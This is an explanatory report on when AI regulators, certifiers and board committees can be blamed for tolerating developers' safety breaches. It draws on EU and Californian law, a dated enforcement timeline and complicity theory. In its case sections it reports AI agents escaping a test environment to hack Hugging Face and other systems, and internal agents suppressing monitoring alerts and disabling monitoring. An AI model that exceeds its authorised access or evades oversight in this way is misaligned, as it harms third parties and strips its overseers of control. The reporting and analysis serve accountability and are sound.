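# Holding regulators, standards bodies and oversight boards to account for AI safety breaches they tolerate

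## AI overseers, their powers and what it means to tolerate a breach

AI developers have legal safety duties in the European Union and a few American states, and several kinds of overseer are supposed to check that they comply. An overseer may be a regulator, a standards body, a certifier or auditor, or a board or safety committee inside the company. Sometimes an overseer learns that a developer has broken a rule and does nothing. Whether the overseer then shares responsibility, and what anyone can do about it, depends on law that mostly developed in fields older than AI.

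Drinking water is one of those fields. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began drawing its water from the Flint River without the corrosion treatment that federal rules required, and lead from old pipes reached people's taps. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned in April 2015 that the treatment was missing. Its regional office pressed the state to fix the problem, but the agency issued no emergency order until January 2016. The EPA's inspector general concluded in October 2016 that the office had had the authority and enough information to issue that order as early as June 2015, and that it had been wrong to think the state's actions barred it from stepping in.

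The Flint water crisis is comparable to AI only in broad outline. Whether a treatment plant adds an anti-corrosion chemical is a yes-or-no fact, and Congress had given the EPA an emergency power to deal with this kind of danger. No US federal agency has a comparable statutory power over the most advanced AI models.

### What counts as tolerating a breach

A tolerated breach is a breach of a binding safety duty that an overseer knows of, has power to act on, and leaves without a response it can justify. All four of these must hold:

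- The developer broke a duty that bound it in law.
- The overseer knew.
- The overseer had a power it could have used.
- The overseer gave no response that it can justify.

An overseer may be justified in responding to a breach with a warning, an agreed repair, or a reasoned decision to assign scarce staff to a worse breach, rather than a fine. At Flint, the dispute is whether the office did enough by pressing the state, since it stopped there because it was mistaken about its own powers.

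An overseer that never learned of a breach has not tolerated it, though it may deserve criticism for not looking. One agency may also know of a breach when the agency with the power to penalize it does not. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, as the law firm O'Melveny explained in *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a report to the Office of Emergency Services does not prove that the attorney general knew of the incident.

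Breaking a promise counts as a breach only if a law binds the developer to it, and SB 53 binds developers to some of their own promises. Its penalty section, which Public.Law reproduces as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers large developers that fail to comply with their own safety frameworks. If such a developer commits in its framework to running a certain test before every release, the attorney general can enforce that commitment. SB 53 creates no such duty if the commitment appears only in a chief executive's blog post. In the EU, developers voluntarily sign the code of practice for general-purpose models (the versatile models behind chatbots and agents), but the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

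Sometimes a duty exists but the overseer lacks the power to enforce it. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. If its officials noticed a breach in the spring of 2026, they could not punish it at the time. Many American agencies lack more basic means of oversight. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, quotes the Brookings researcher Alex Engler as saying that they lack the authority to make firms keep data, code and models, the authority to subpoena them, and the technical ability to audit the systems.

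An ongoing investigation is harder to tell from tolerance. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings would probably open in December or January, while a spokesperson insisted that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". It would be unfair to call that tolerance yet. California had already gone further. Its attorney general announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and he sued on 16 November. None of the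 AI statutes sets a deadline after which a slow inquiry counts as tolerance. A sensible test is whether each step leads to another and whether the overseer has done anything about the danger in the meantime.

The European inquiry also faces a dispute over whether the AI Act applies. Some lawyers argue that the Act binds only models already on the market, not those in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's response that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could close the inquiry without tolerating a breach, because the Act would not have applied.

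### Who can act in late 2026

The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose AI models and entrusts this work to its AI Office, according to the law firm Freshfields. National authorities handle other AI systems in their own countries, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

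The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the rules for fining these providers. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, show it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine a provider just for withholding information it formally requested. The procedural safeguards all protect the company facing a fine, and Article 101 offers nothing to a person who thinks the Commission should have fined a company but didn't. Fines by national authorities fall under Article 99, whose text appears in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*.

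New York's counterpart to SB 53 is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a new state office called DIGIT will implement it, and the attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, will sue for the main penalties. Legislators had already cut those penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois will add independent safety audits from the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Inside the companies, overseers' powers depend on what the board has granted. OpenAI, for example, announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release.

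| Overseer and remit | What it can do | Most it can fine or claim | Since | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission through its AI Office: general-purpose models | Demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective steps, restrict market access, fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 | European Commission; Help Net Security |
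| National authorities under the AI Act: other AI systems | Investigate, require corrections, fine | 7% or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for breaches by operators and notified bodies | 2 August 2026; high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Hannes Snellman; Help Net Security |
| California's attorney general: large frontier developers under SB 53 | Sue for a civil penalty | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Public.Law; The Paypers |
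| New York's attorney general and DIGIT: frontier developers under the RAISE Act | Register developers and collect reports (DIGIT); sue for penalties (attorney general) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; separately, $1,000 a day for filing failures | 1 January 2027 | National Law Review |
| Certifiers and auditors: the products or procedures they check | Refuse or withdraw a certificate, report failings | Nothing | Illinois audits from the start of 2027; EU certification with the high-risk rules | The Paypers |
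| Board safety committees: their own company | Question managers; delay a release if the board has granted that power | Nothing | Varies; OpenAI's since 2024 | OpenAI's announcement |

The maximum European fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, regardless of the developer's size. The total penalty there depends heavily on how many violations a single failure counts as, which the penalty section does not specify.

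The two American statutes also let nobody else step in if the attorney general fails to act. Only the attorney general may sue for the SB 53 penalty, and the RAISE Act creates no private right of action, so a person harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Act itself. European law is more open in at least one area. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery, and people can complain to the authorities about a breach or go straight to court, according to the Commission statement reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

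### Where there is nothing to enforce

Britain has no frontier AI statute. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but developers cooperate voluntarily and the institute cannot issue orders or fines. Britain's data protection, competition and online safety regulators enforce their own laws against AI companies, and can tolerate breaches of those laws. But a developer that skips a dangerous-capability test breaks no frontier-safety rule that a British overseer could enforce.

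The situation is similar at the federal level in the United States. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the Take It Down Act, which covers non-consensual intimate imagery, as the main federal AI-specific law so far.

The state laws have a less visible gap in their penalties. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report critical safety incidents. Its penalty section covers only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but risks no penalty under that section. The RAISE Act's main penalties have the same limit. An attorney general who does not act on such a breach may have no power under the statute to do so.

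### Omissions, discretion, immunity and proof

In English and American law, an omission, or failure to act, is usually not wrongful unless there was a duty to act. A lifeguard on shift has a duty to rescue a drowning stranger, but a passer-by generally does not. Regulators are harder to classify because statutes often give them powers without a duty to use them. Under Article 101, the Commission "may" fine. SB 53 has firmer wording, since a developer in breach "shall be subject to" a penalty, but nothing in the section obliges the attorney general to sue.

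Enforcement discretion is a regulator's freedom to decide which breaches to pursue, when and how. It exists because no regulator has the staff to pursue every breach. It also covers the choice of legal tool. The caption of California's suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which offer more than a capped penalty. The attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). So an overseer that has not used the obvious AI statute may still have responded.

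Immunity blocks a claim even when the official clearly did wrong. Governments keep it partly so that fear of lawsuits does not shape public policy, and its scope varies considerably between countries.

The burden of proof normally falls on whoever brings the case. In a civil claim that usually means showing that something is more likely than not, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone suing an overseer over a tolerated breach in effect has to prove both the developer's breach and the overseer's failure. The developer's breach can be hard to prove because, as NTIA warned, the opacity of AI systems makes it difficult for regulators to establish whether a system complies with the law. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (that is, liable without fault), which would leave plaintiffs to prove negligence.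 Anat Lior, who works in the same field, was more hopeful, saying that a court may infer fault from the event alone if a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference would help a case against the developer, but it wouldn't show what the overseer knew.

### Three meanings of "accountable"

People who want an overseer "held to account" may want it to explain itself, to take the blame, or to be liable, meaning that a court can order it to act, make it pay or punish it. In the Flint water crisis, the inspector general's review was meant to provide an explanation. The EPA's regional administrator resigned but then disputed the blame, telling a congressional committee that she did not think anyone at the agency had done anything wrong. Residents who sued the federal government for damages wanted to hold it liable, which neither the review nor the resignation could do. An overseer can owe a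 full public explanation and deserve harsh blame yet be immune from every damages claim. It can also lose in court over an honest mistake about its powers, for which few people would blame it much.

### What to ask, and in what order

The questions below cover the overseer's power before its knowledge, because a body that had no power to act on a breach cannot be guilty of tolerating it, whatever it knew. In 2026, many AI cases will end at the first question because the overseer lacked that power.

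1. Which rule did the developer break, and did that rule bind this developer on that date?
2. What evidence shows the breach?
3. Which overseer had power to act on this breach at the time?
4. What did that overseer itself know, as opposed to a neighbouring agency, and from what date?
5. What did it do, and what reason did it give then?
6. Does the person complaining want an explanation, blame or a court's remedy?
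7. If a court's remedy, did the overseer owe that person a duty to act, and does discretion or immunity protect it?

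## Showing that an overseer knew of a breach and let it stand

Whether an overseer tolerated a breach depends heavily on dates. Someone has to establish when the rule began to bind the developer, when the developer broke it, when the overseer found out, when the overseer had the power to act, and when it first acted. With this timeline, some accusations prove unfounded, and others turn out to involve a few weeks of neglect rather than a year.

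The inspector general's review of the Flint water crisis is a good model. It faulted the EPA for not acting from June 2015 onward, although the agency first learned of the problem in April. An overseer deserves some time to check a first warning, because a sensible official usually could not have acted on it the same day.

### Building the record

The first step is to establish the exact wording of the duty that applied on the day of the breach. This is harder with AI developers than with water suppliers, because the binding words may be in the company's own safety framework, which the company can rewrite. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. A framework downloaded in June may not be the one that bound the company in February, so dated copies are worth keeping.

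The case next needs evidence that the developer broke the duty. The strongest evidence is an admission by the developer, followed by findings from someone independent who had access to the facts. An accusation is weaker than either, even when a state makes it. In its suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office pleads its facts "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

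The date of knowledge needs the most care, because each kind of document proves something different.

| What reached the overseer, or came from it | What it can prove | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complaint from an outside group | The overseer had the allegation on the day it arrived | The allegation may be wrong |
| A developer's incident report | The overseer had the developer's own account | It may have gone to a different agency; SB 53 also exempts these reports from California's public records law |
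| A press article with a comment from the overseer | The overseer's press staff knew by that day | Nobody with power to act may have read it |
| A whistleblower's report | The overseer had facts from inside the company | The overseer may have to keep its existence secret |
| A "qualified alert" from the EU's scientific panel on AI | The AI Office had a formal expert warning about a model | The panel warns of a risk, which need not involve a breach |
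| The overseer's own letter, subpoena or lawsuit | The latest date by which it knew | It may have known long before |

An overseer that receives an accusation has notice of a possible breach. It knows of a breach only when it has facts that establish one, and it may have to investigate to get them. An overseer that has notice and refuses to investigate hasn't tolerated a known breach in the strict sense, but many areas of law treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

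The list of the overseer's powers should cover everything it could have used on that date, including general consumer law and any agreement the developer had signed with it. A second list should give each step the overseer took, with its date and the reason the overseer gave at the time. Reasons first given after a scandal deserve less weight, since the overseer has had time to come up with better ones.

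If the overseer has given no reason, a dated letter is the easiest way to get one. The letter should set out the rule that was broken, the evidence of the breach and the overseer's power to act, and ask for a decision or an explanation by a set date. A reply puts that decision or explanation on record. Even without a reply, the overseer can't claim after the date of the letter that nobody told it about the breach.

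The count of days should start when the overseer both knew of the breach and had the power to act on it, and end when it took its first step to address that particular breach. Counting to the final penalty would make careful regulators look negligent.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the first week of February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to classify its models' risks before release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Fortune, 10 February).

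The framework called for safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that it only needed them when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The model had not shown that ability, according to the company's tests and internal experts. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

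The first dispute is about what the rule meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he saw no ambiguity after reading the documents. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Contract law gives that argument some support, since courts often read an unclear term against whoever wrote it, and OpenAI wrote this one. But courts also tend to read penalty laws narrowly, to avoid punishing people for breaking a rule they could reasonably have understood differently. SB 53 doesn't specify which approach applies when the unclear wording is in a developer's framework.

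The second dispute is about whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones. The Midas Project replied that the company therefore couldn't prove the model lacked the ability, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

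This seems to be the stronger of the Midas Project's points, because it holds even if OpenAI was right about the wording. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on an ability that it could not measure well, and it resolved that uncertainty in favour of releasing the model. Still, OpenAI did have a test, even if it was a weak one. SB 53 also gives developers a lot of discretion. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and don't violate it.

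All this makes it arguable that the company broke its framework. To say that the company broke the law and the state let it would require a ruling or an admission, and nobody had either in February.

The attorney general's response doesn't help much either. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing California's laws, including the new AI ones, but could not comment on investigations, "even to confirm or deny" them. So by 10 February the office had notice of the allegation, at least through its press staff, and it had the power to sue for a penalty. But its refusal to comment doesn't show whether it acted on the allegation. Confirming an inquiry can hurt an innocent company or warn a guilty one, so the office would have given Fortune the same answer even if it was investigating.

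On 16 November, 279 days after that article, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. But the press accounts describe the suit as concerning how the company tested its models, and they don't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. They don't establish that the suit was the office's answer to the Midas Project.

The most innocent explanation is that lawyers in the office read the framework, decided that the ambiguity would defeat a penalty claim, and worked on something else. That would be an ordinary use of enforcement discretion. A harsher explanation is that the office passed up the first real chance to test whether developers' frameworks bind them. The known facts fit both explanations. The obvious next step would be to ask the office in writing for the status of the complaint, though it could refuse on the same grounds as before.

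### From the Hugging Face attack to the lawsuit

The record of the July attack is much fuller. Hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days afterwards. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press.

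That makes 21 July a reasonable date for the attorney general's knowledge, and Bonta's own words support it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter item relaying a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He presumably meant to reassure people, but the remark also rules out a later claim that the office first heard of the attack in the autumn.

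The dates of the next steps are less clear. In its release about the subpoena, the California Attorney General's Office said Bonta had served it "yesterday" and had announced the formal investigation "last month". The release has two timestamps, one from late on 30 September and one from the next morning, so "last month" could be August or September. A local news site reposted the release on 2 October, which suggests that "yesterday" was 1 October. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also puts the subpoena in October, while the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* puts it in September.

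The California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), helps to settle these dates. It has a first stamp of 15 November and a second from the morning of 16 November, and it says that Bonta sued "today". He sued on the 16th, so the office evidently loads its releases the day before it issues them. If the subpoena release followed the same pattern, it came out on 1 October, Bonta served the subpoena on 30 September, and he announced the investigation in September rather than August. The newsletter covered the investigation on 6 September, so he must have announced it in the first days of the month.

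Counting from 21 July, the office took at most 47 days to announce a formal investigation, 71 days to serve the subpoena and 118 days to sue. Each step followed from the one before and was more serious. At Flint, the EPA issued an emergency order about seven months after it could have done so. The comparison is rough and understates California's relative speed, because a lawsuit needs more preparation than an emergency order.

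Other states give a better comparison, because their attorneys general learned of the same attack at about the same time. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes California's suit as the first by any state over the cyberattacks, and reports that several other attorneys general were investigating. Fifteen states had joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In announcing the same demand, the Iowa Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to the states. A written statement like this shows that an overseer knew of the risk by that date. If one of these states takes no further step, its critics will ask why it responded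 to an imminent risk with only a demand for information.

### Was 118 days too slow?

The best criticism of California is that the danger continued while Bonta's office investigated. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. Bonta cites this disclosure in the complaint, according to the Associated Press. A critic could argue that his office should have asked a judge for a temporary order in August and gathered the rest of its evidence later.

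In response, the office says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered "detailed questions", the Los Angeles Times reported. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information. He also pointed the Associated Press to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published, and to its stronger safeguards. The office and OpenAI therefore disagree about who caused the delay, but nobody can fairly say the office let a breach stand during these four months.

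IBTimes UK, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The starting date could change depending on when OpenAI made them. If it did so after July, in answer to the state's questions, the office learned of a pattern late and acted on it quickly. If some of the reports arrived in the spring, the office had a warning from OpenAI itself before the attack on Hugging Face, and someone should ask what it did in response.

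The date of an incident doesn't show when an overseer learned of it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, but that doesn't mean he knew about it in June. Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. An overseer shouldn't be held accountable for the time when the developer kept it unaware of a breach, unless it had reason to investigate.

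Hindsight can also distort the judgement. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and, as CBS News reports, notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. His critics could argue that he should have foreseen it too, since those warnings were public and the Midas Project had complained in February about the safeguards on a model with high cyber risk.

A fair test is to list only the information the office had the day before the attack and ask what a sensible official would have done with it. The February complaint concerned a model that OpenAI had released, while the July attack came from experimental models it was still testing. An official could not have known from that complaint, or from general warnings about AI and hacking, that a particular test environment was about to fail. The answer would be different if the office already had many reports from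 OpenAI about agents escaping from tests.

Bonta also had more influence over OpenAI than the AI statutes gave him. According to Shopifreaks, when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with it that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That agreement counts among his powers from the day he signed it. It also gives critics a reason to scrutinize his office more closely, because the office had already asked OpenAI for security promises and had an interest in showing that they worked.

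Pusateri complained that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. The suit against OpenAI doesn't show that the office is tolerating breaches by Anthropic. Anyone who suspects that would need a separate record for Anthropic, covering the duty and the dates in that case.

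### Why California didn't sue under SB 53

The complaint makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In it, Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is for public nuisance, which in California means a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

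SB 53 doesn't appear in the complaint's caption, but Bonta might still use it to support his argument. California courts let a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition claim, and that statute need not appear in the caption.

Money is probably not the reason for the choice. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Matching that maximum would take 200 violations by each defendant. The total could be much higher, though, because California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement once for every person it reached.

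The other remedies are a better explanation. The suit would require OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through the alleged misconduct, in addition to giving up profits. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would also force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53's penalty section provides for a civil penalty but not for any of these orders.

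SB 53 may also fit the facts badly. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes losing control of a model, but only if this causes death or bodily injury, which breaking into another company's servers does not. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but the state would have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which the statute defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the state instead sued OpenAI for breaking its own framework, it would have to find a promise in the framework that covered this kind of internal testing. A claim that OpenAI misled the public about its testing avoids most of these problems.

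The choice of statutes therefore looks like ordinary legal strategy, and it isn't evidence that the office knew of an SB 53 breach and chose not to act on it. Its drawback is that a ruling on nuisance or unfair competition may not clarify how strictly developers' frameworks bind them, a question the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint could have tested. There may also be no ruling against OpenAI, which disputes the case. When Bonta filed, no court had decided whether the company had broken any California law or created a nuisance.

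### The AI Office since August

The EU's AI Office could have learned of the Hugging Face attack from public reports on 21 July, but its enforcement powers only began on 2 August, so those 12 days don't count against it.

Mätzler dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, 22 days after the powers began. Some accounts give 29 August, which would be 27 days after. Mätzler's date is the better one to use because it comes from a legal commentary on the requests themselves, and the five-day difference doesn't affect whether the Office was slow.

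It matters more whether the August requests were about the attack. A request for information proves that the Office was using its new powers, but not that it was pursuing a particular breach. The requests that clearly concerned escaped agents went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, between 60 and 90 days after the powers began. Anyone accusing the Office of delay should use that longer figure, and anyone defending it should find out what it asked in August before citing the shorter August figure.

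Those two or three months have a plausible innocent explanation. The AI Act lets the Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before sending a formal request, so the Office may have held many meetings without acting publicly. It also had to take a position in the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing, and a mistake there could have made it lose its first big case.

However, a Commission official has since taken the view that the Act can apply to an escaped model. If the Office already held that view in August, it had a reason to ask OpenAI about the attack in the first week it had the power to do so. The attack was publicly known, and a letter asking for documents would have committed the Office to very little.

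Civil society groups have called on the Office to use its full range of powers, from requests for information up to fines. They are right that requests alone won't make anyone safer, but the Office must meet certain conditions before using its stronger powers. For example, it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it has to hear a company out before fining it. An overseer that skipped these steps to look tough might lose in court, and the breach would then go unpunished for longer.

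The Commission has been more open than California about where its inquiry stands. Its spokesperson described the stage it had reached, while the California attorney general's office wouldn't say in February whether an inquiry existed. Nothing can be inferred from the silence of an overseer that never comments, but there is more reason to ask why when one that has been describing its progress stops.

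The period in which Bloomberg expected formal proceedings to open ends on 31 January, 182 days after the Commission gained its powers. If that date passes without proceedings or an explanation, the accusation that the Office tolerated a breach will be much stronger than it was in the autumn. The accusers would still have to rule out that the Office had quietly concluded the Act didn't apply, which they can do by asking it in writing.

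## When failing to sanction a wrong makes an overseer complicit

A timeline can show that an overseer knew of a breach, had the power to act and had no good excuse for failing to. It doesn't settle how much of the blame for the breach the overseer shares. The developer skipped the test or lost control of its agents, and people aren't normally to blame for wrongs they merely failed to stop.

Philosophers treat failing to sanction a wrong as a question of complicity, meaning responsibility for one's part in someone else's wrong. They mostly write about thieves, torturers and aid workers rather than regulators, so applying their theories to AI takes some interpretation.

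### What office adds to a bystander's duty

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asked who besides the thief must repay what was stolen. *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken*, an article in his *Summa Theologiae*, lists nine ways to take part in a theft. Six are active, such as ordering the theft, advising it or sheltering the thief. The other three are staying silent, not preventing the theft and not denouncing it.

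Aquinas held that someone who keeps silent about a theft, or fails to prevent or report it, owes restitution only if he was "able and bound" to prevent it. A passer-by who watches a burglary and keeps quiet therefore owes the victim nothing. But people in authority owe restitution if thieves prosper through their neglect, because they draw a salary for preserving justice. Aquinas also considered the objection that nobody has to risk his life to protect someone else's property. He replied that princes have public authority and run no great danger in confronting a thief.

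Both points apply fairly well to AI overseers. An attorney general's staff are paid to enforce the law, and suing a developer doesn't put their lives at risk. A certifier is also paid to check, even though its fee comes from the company it checks. The argument from salary is weaker for volunteers on a standards committee.

It is harder to say when a modern overseer is "bound" to punish a breach. The European Commission "may" fine a provider, so it has no general duty to. But an official whose job includes deciding whether to punish a breach has a duty to make that decision and to have a reason for it. An overseer fails in this duty if it never considers the breach, but does not necessarily fail if it considers the breach and declines to act.

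Aquinas's scheme is also about repayment, which limits its use here. He says that if someone orders a theft and the theft never happens, there is nothing to restore. Many AI breaches also leave no victim to repay, such as when a developer releases a model without a promised test and nobody gets hurt, but an overseer that ignored the missing test could still deserve blame.

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) offers a more general explanation of why office matters. He argues that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, whoever commits it. Taken alone, this would make people complicit in a vast number of wrongs. He avoids that result by asking who is best placed to intervene. People usually know more about their own conduct and have more control over it, so it often makes sense for them to leave other people's wrongs to someone else, such as the wrongdoer's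 mother, his teacher or the law.

Everyone else leaves the job of sanctioning AI safety breaches to bodies such as AI regulators, which can demand documents that a journalist will never see. A regulator therefore can't use the bystander's best excuse, that somebody better placed should deal with the problem. Williams (2018) similarly writes in *Regulation Enables* that a regulatory authority exists to take responsibility for standards in its area and may be open to blame if it regulates badly.

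### Taking part in the wrong

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are complicit in what a group does, and share responsibility for it, if they intentionally do their part, even if that part made no difference. *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (Donohue, 2021) explains one of his examples, the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. No single pilot's bombs determined whether the firestorm happened, but each pilot was complicit in it.

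On this account, a passive regulator doesn't seem to be complicit. A state attorney general who never acts on a complaint hasn't joined the developer's project, and may even disapprove of it. Overseers closer to the company can be complicit because they may take part in its project. A board safety committee does this when it clears a model for release, as does a certifier that knowingly issues an undeserved certificate so that a product can go on sale.

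Kutz accepts that someone can be complicit by doing nothing, as when a guard becomes an accomplice to a burglary by deliberately not sounding the alarm. A regulator would resemble that guard if it stalled an inquiry so that a favoured company could launch first, but not if it stalled because the case looked like too much trouble.

In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) widens Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough for complicity, whether or not it has any effect. That would cover a safety committee member who votes for a release with misgivings. It still doesn't cover the attorney general, because knowing about a project isn't participating in it.

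Donohue has a good objection to making participation a requirement. She imagines a company where sexual harassment is common. Harassment isn't one of the company's goals, so employees don't become complicit in it by working towards those goals. If the theory covers everything that goes on at the company, then all the employees are complicit, including those who reported the harassment. Complicity seems to depend on how each employee responded, for example by laughing, staying silent or objecting. The same is true of officials who learn of a safety breach. Intentional participation may be one way to become complicit, but it can't be the only one.

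### How an omission can contribute

Gardner holds that complicity requires a causal contribution. Wrongdoers and their accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through the wrongdoer's actions. In his example, a parent who locks a toddler in the house for a month without food kills the child, while a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child has not killed it but may be complicit in the killing.

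A regulator's omission can work the same way. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for sabotage before release. It skips the test twice, and the regulator knows but does nothing. Before the third release, the developer's managers conclude that nobody will punish them and skip the test again. If a fine for the first breach would have changed their minds, the regulator's inaction made a difference to the third breach. It did so through the managers' decision, for which they remain responsible.

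People readily treat a failure to act as a cause, as when they say that a toddler died because its parent didn't feed it. They are comparing what happened with what would have happened if the parent had done what was expected.

The bigger problem is that this comparison identifies too many causes. A rival company, a newspaper or a legislature might also have prevented the third breach. The duties of office help here, because they pick out the omissions that deserve blame. An overseer's omission has to have made a difference, and the overseer must also have had a duty to act. (Courts have their own tests of causation for damages claims.)

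In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, a reply to fellow legal philosopher Michael Moore, Gardner (2008) stressed that accomplices contribute in different ways. The evidence needed against an overseer therefore depends on how it contributed. It might have failed to stop a developer that it could have stopped, and its critics would then need to show that enforcement would have worked. It might also have reassured the developer, in which case they would need to show that the developer noticed its silence and took comfort from it.

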